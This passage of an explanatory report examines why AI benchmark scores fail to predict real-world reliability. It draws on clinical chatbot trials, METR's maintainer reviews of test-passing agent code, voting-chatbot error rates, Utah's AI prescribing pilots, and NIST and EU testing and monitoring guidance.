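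The results also don't fit the claim very well. The share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% for an early version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38% for Polaris 3.0. The study's abstract gives no benchmark scores to compare with these figures, so it can't show that a strong score hid a weakness. The share with advice that could cause severe harm went from 0.06% to 0.10% and then to 0.00%, though a rate that rounds to 0.00% could still be as high as 1 call in 20,000. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which covers the next version of the product, reports on live patient interactions as well as simulated conversations with clinicians. Live calls are much closer to what Bengio and colleagues describe, but the company is still assessing its own product.

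### Software that passes its tests

Automated tests check whether code does what it should on particular inputs. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to change. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of the passing solutions was ready to use without changes.

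METR then ran a larger comparison with newer agents, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had adopted, and the estimate allows for this strictness. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The result therefore measures how far to trust a benchmark score, and an agent working with a reviewer might do much better.

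In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI published figures from its own research teams on current models doing real work. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a team's overall rate would depend heavily on its mix of tasks.

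These tasks are more realistic than benchmark tasks because researchers needed them done. But OpenAI estimated the success of its own agents, and its staff chose which tasks to hand over. The rise since March would overstate the models' improvement if staff learned over the summer what agents do well and chose tasks accordingly, and understate it if they handed over harder work as the models got better.

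### Questions about voting

Questions about voting logistics, such as deadlines and polling places, have definite right answers, but the answers change and differ from place to place. "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters" (NPR, November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the test, found that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Most people ask only one chatbot, so few face the average rate. Even at one error in ten, a voter who asks five questions has a 41% chance of at least one wrong answer, if the errors are independent.

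Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The objection is fair in principle, since voters use the full product, but the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure for that product may be out of date. The test doesn't show whether anyone missed a deadline or went to the wrong place because of a chatbot.

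### An attempt to generalise from 28 cases

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that failures of this kind are systematic across education, healthcare, software and law. It collects 28 cases and sorts many of them into three patterns. In the first, developers measure a convenient substitute for what matters. For example, one US health algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and at the same risk score Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In the second, short-term success with AI hides a lack of lasting skill. In the third, a good average hides poor results for some groups.

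The cases reveal useful patterns but can't establish how common those patterns are. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't say how they searched for cases or decided which to include. They present every case as one in which a system did well on a benchmark and failed in use, so the collection can't show what share of systems fail. At least nine of the cases don't involve generative AI, including a 2011 review of tutoring software and a study of heart monitors in intensive care. One case extrapolates from psychology experiments on memory to what AI summaries would "plausibly" do to students. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of cases, elsewhere giving it as 25 and 24.

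Their definition of usefulness is more valuable than their count. They define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a set of measures of the person's ability to reach a goal in a particular setting. The baseline can be their ability before using the system or their ability at the same time without it. Although the models had far more knowledge than their users, the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested had negative utility against the second baseline for naming conditions and roughly none for choosing what to do, which no score for a model alone could have revealed.

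### Where the studies agree and where they clash

In both the British experiment and the Kenyan trial, the model produced good advice much more often than people acted on it. A more accurate model would do little to change this unless it also got better at drawing out information or persuading people to accept sound advice. In METR's comparisons, by contrast, the code itself fell short of what maintainers wanted, and a better model could fix that directly.

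The results differ most for GPT-4o, which improved the recorded decisions of Kenyan clinicians but did not help the British public. The clinicians' training is an obvious explanation, because they know what to write down and can judge a suggestion, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI help made radiologists no better at reading chest X-rays and physicians only slightly better at diagnosis. AI Consult also gave its suggestions without being asked, at the moment of a decision, after Penda had spent months adjusting when it should do so. No study has yet varied the users and the design separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

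The ranking of products also varies by field. Claude had the fewest problematic answers of the four chatbots in the 2025 test of medical advice, but a higher error rate than ChatGPT or Copilot on voting logistics in 2026. The two tests used different versions of Claude and different standards for a bad answer, so the subject may not be the only reason for the change. Still, a hospital that chose a chatbot by its voting results, or an election office that chose one by its medical results, could easily pick the wrong product.

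## How deployment testing works and what standards bodies propose

An organisation that wants to know whether an AI product will be reliable in its own work has to test it there. It defines the job and an acceptable failure rate, tries the product on real cases and with the people who will use it, releases it in stages, monitors it, and retests it whenever something changes. A prescribing pilot in Utah includes most of these steps.

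### Defining the job and the tolerable failure rate

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, excludes severe acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. It chooses among preapproved treatments using facial photographs and structured clinical data.

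These limits make testing much easier. A tester can list every treatment the system might prescribe and decide in advance which patients shouldn't get each one. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that answers any question. Mistakes with a skin cream are also usually less dangerous than mistakes with pills, so a higher failure rate is tolerable.

The failure rate a service can tolerate depends on how many people will use the system and what a failure does to them. Suppose a service expects 10,000 patients a year. If it can accept 100 prescriptions that don't work well, it can tolerate a 1% rate of that kind of failure. If it can accept only one serious allergic reaction, the rate must be no more than 1 in 10,000. The service should write down what counts as each kind of failure before testing starts. Otherwise staff may decide after seeing the results that an awkward case wasn't a failure.

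### Trying the product on real cases and with real users

The test cases should be a random sample of the cases the product will handle, or every case over some period, because people who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones. Nolla Health says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams, so disagreement doesn't always mean the system was wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the clinicians saw the system's choice before making their own.

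Users then need to try the whole product, because people often leave out what a model needs to know, as the British chatbot experiment showed. A patient might take the photograph in bad light or forget to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne creams. NIST has piloted methods for this kind of test. The pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), included field testing, questionnaires for the testers and expert labelling of their conversations with the AI. Comparing the labels with the questionnaires can reveal errors that users didn't notice.

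### Releasing the product in stages

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports that the middle stage covers 500 patients, so sampling would begin after 600. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

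While a physician approves every prescription, a harmful one can be stopped before it reaches the patient. Once the physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, the patient may already have used the cream for a day. If the physician checks only a sample, a mistake may go unnoticed unless the patient complains. Suppose a software update makes 1% of prescriptions harmful and the physician checks 20 a week. Each week's sample has only an 18% chance of including a harmful one, so finding one would take five or six weeks on average. Checking 100 a week raises the chance to 63%.

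Someone also has to decide when to move to the next stage and when to stop. Utah has already had a dispute about this over an earlier pilot, begun in January 2026, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as described in the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Such disputes are easier to settle if everyone involved agrees before launch which results would stop a pilot.

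### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a physician reviews n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
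|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if Utah's first 500 patients all do well, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 170. That rate may be acceptable for mild skin irritation but not for serious reactions. One failure among the 500 would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 105.

The rule suits rare, serious failures. If every disagreement with a physician counted as a failure, a system with 96% agreement would have less than a 2% chance of a perfect record over 100 cases. For common failures, the tester should report the observed rate with a margin of error.

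The bound also covers only failures that the physician would notice. If the physician misses half of all failures, the upper bound after 500 clean reviews is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Some failures, such as irritation that develops over weeks, don't appear in the prescription, so the service also has to contact patients later.

### Why the evidence weakens over time

The calculation assumes that future patients resemble the earlier ones. Suppose 25 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, on which inflammation can look different in a photograph. Even with no failures among those 25, the upper bound for patients like them is about 11%. If the service later attracts many more such patients (a distribution shift), the 0.6% figure no longer describes its overall risk.

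The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same. A new version of the model may fail where the old one succeeded, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The tester can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on stored cases. If it makes the same choice as the old version in 490 of 500 cases, the physician needs to review only the other 10. This works well for a system that reads a photograph and a form, but less well for a chatbot, because a different reply would have changed what the patient wrote next.

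A clinic that sees 100 patients a week can't show that any one version of a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases just by counting its own cases. It would need almost six years to collect the 30,000 cases required, and developers replace their models much more often than that. The clinic has to pool results with other clinics or find other ways to prevent harm, such as Utah's restriction to skin treatments.

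### Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour and effects while it is in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-4) divides it into six categories, based on three workshops and 87 papers. The examples below show what each category could mean for an acne service.

| Category | Question | Possible measure |
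|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Prescriptions a physician would change |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow responses |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and get good results? | Patients who misread the instructions |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Prescriptions obtained with someone else's photograph |
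| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Prescriptions issued to minors |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Waiting times for patients with serious skin disease |

Functionality monitoring measures reliability most directly, but monitoring the other categories can show why a product stops working well. For example, no measure of the model's medical knowledge would have revealed the slow software in the Kenyan clinics.

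NIST's summary of the findings lists gaps that affect all six categories, including a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring methods and poor arrangements for sharing information. Other problems are specific to one category, such as detecting when performance gets worse. This is hard because nobody knows the right answer for most cases in daily use. Complaints and overruled decisions are easy to count, but the counts can fall because users have stopped checking. Expert review is more direct, but an organisation can use it for only some cases. The workshop participants also left basic questions open, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks. In NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues report these views without testing any solutions, so the report is more useful for identifying gaps than for deciding how to fill them.

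Sharing information matters most for rare failures. A clinic with 5,000 patients a year would see a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every two years and might take it for bad luck. Twenty such clinics that pooled their reports would see about ten a year. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names incident sharing and the collection of evidence among areas for future work. (Some recent NIST publications use "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones used "AI".)

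### Voluntary guidance from NIST

The 2025 International AI Safety Report criticised the lack of standard requirements for testing. NIST has since published several documents on the subject, but organisations do not have to follow them.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft with advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that organisations can't answer every question about a system with automated benchmarks, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money.

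In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton team that measured agents' consistency and robustness asks that the final version treat reliability as an objective in its own right, alongside capability. The draft presents the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. The team wants repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, along with reworded instructions and simulated tool faults. They also want test reports to state whether the AI will act alone or with a person checking it, since 90% accuracy may be enough with a person checking but far too low without one.

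The researchers are recommending their own methods, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks. Five attempts also cost about five times as much as one. That expense seems justified for an agent that issues refunds without review, but it may not be for a tool that suggests wording to an editor.

NIST AI 200-2, the subject of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to deployment testing. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft gives a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, with a worked example. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which an acne clinic could apply as follows:

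- **Articulate and organize:** the clinic states that it needs to know whether the system can safely prescribe to adults with mild acne.
- **Define and construct:** it chooses what to measure and builds tests, which the draft calls Events and Tools.
- **Apply and measure:** it runs the tests and collects data on each concept it wants to measure.
- **Synthesize and interrogate:** it works out which conclusions the results support.

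Marks, a risk consultant, likes that the framework has no standard list of tests, but he fears that organisations will turn it into a checklist anyway. He suggests that managers ask what an evaluation didn't test before they rely on it. Without a standard list, though, two clinics could both follow the framework and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

NIST also runs its own tests. In its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model the same way and publishes the results. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the initial tasks involve controlling quantum dots (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000) and recognising public safety emergencies in images (3,000). Using unpublished data guards against memorization, but NIST's question-and-answer page,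 *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the newest draft, which concerns uplift, usually defined as how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The British chatbot experiment made this kind of comparison by including a group without chatbots.

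| NIST document | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026, comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring | Published March 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Assessments for a particular use | Draft of August 2026, comments closed 6 October |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | Draft of November 2026, comments open until 22 February 2027 |

### International guidance and standards

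Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, adversarial testing or the evaluation of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2 and the Princeton study. A hospital choosing a product would need help with these matters, above all with judging whether a result applies to its own patients.

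ISO and IEC publish formal international standards, and their joint committee on AI is SC 42. In July 2025 NIST outlined a "zero draft" of a testing standard, a starting text that a US committee could propose to SC 42. NIST planned a general framework for designing suitable tests, without detailed instructions on methods. If SC 42 took up the draft, NIST would have no more say over the result than other contributors.

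### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for accuracy and robustness, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and many medical devices. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft briefs would normally not be classed as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Other articles require them to test against thresholds set in advance and to monitor their systems after sale.

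The Act doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable for any particular use. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support these duties, but they missed their 2025 deadlines. The standards will be voluntary, though a company that follows them can be legally presumed to comply. As originally passed, the Act applied the duties to uses such as hiring from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards weren't ready.

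Utah can relax its own rules for a pilot, but it can't waive federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration. State approval therefore doesn't settle which tests the law requires.

### Tailored tests and common ones

Tests designed for one use measure what a buyer needs to know, but they are expensive. If a physician needs five minutes per case, reviewing 500 cases takes about 42 hours and reviewing 30,000 takes 2,500 hours. A large hospital group could pay for the smaller review and perhaps the larger one, but a small clinic might struggle to pay for either. The clinic would also have trouble comparing its results with anyone else's if each organisation chose its own cases and definition of failure.

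Views on testing standards partly reflect the interests of those who hold them. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives that includes leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's plan for a standard that helps people design tests "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Its members would bear much of the cost of prescribed tests. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues for public, standardised testing tools because AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. Taylor founded NIST's AI centre and now runs an AI company. Public tools would let outsiders check a developer's claims, though the test questions may have to stay secret.

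Organisations can share some of the work without using identical tests. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a health industry coalition, recommends common measures for chatbots that give general health advice. Hospitals could apply those measures to their own patients' questions and still compare results. In AITE, an organisation can supply its own data and task, and NIST scores all the models the same way. But AITE tests models rather than finished products with their users. A buyer could sensibly use common tests to draw up a shortlist, then spend its own money on testing the one or two products it might install.
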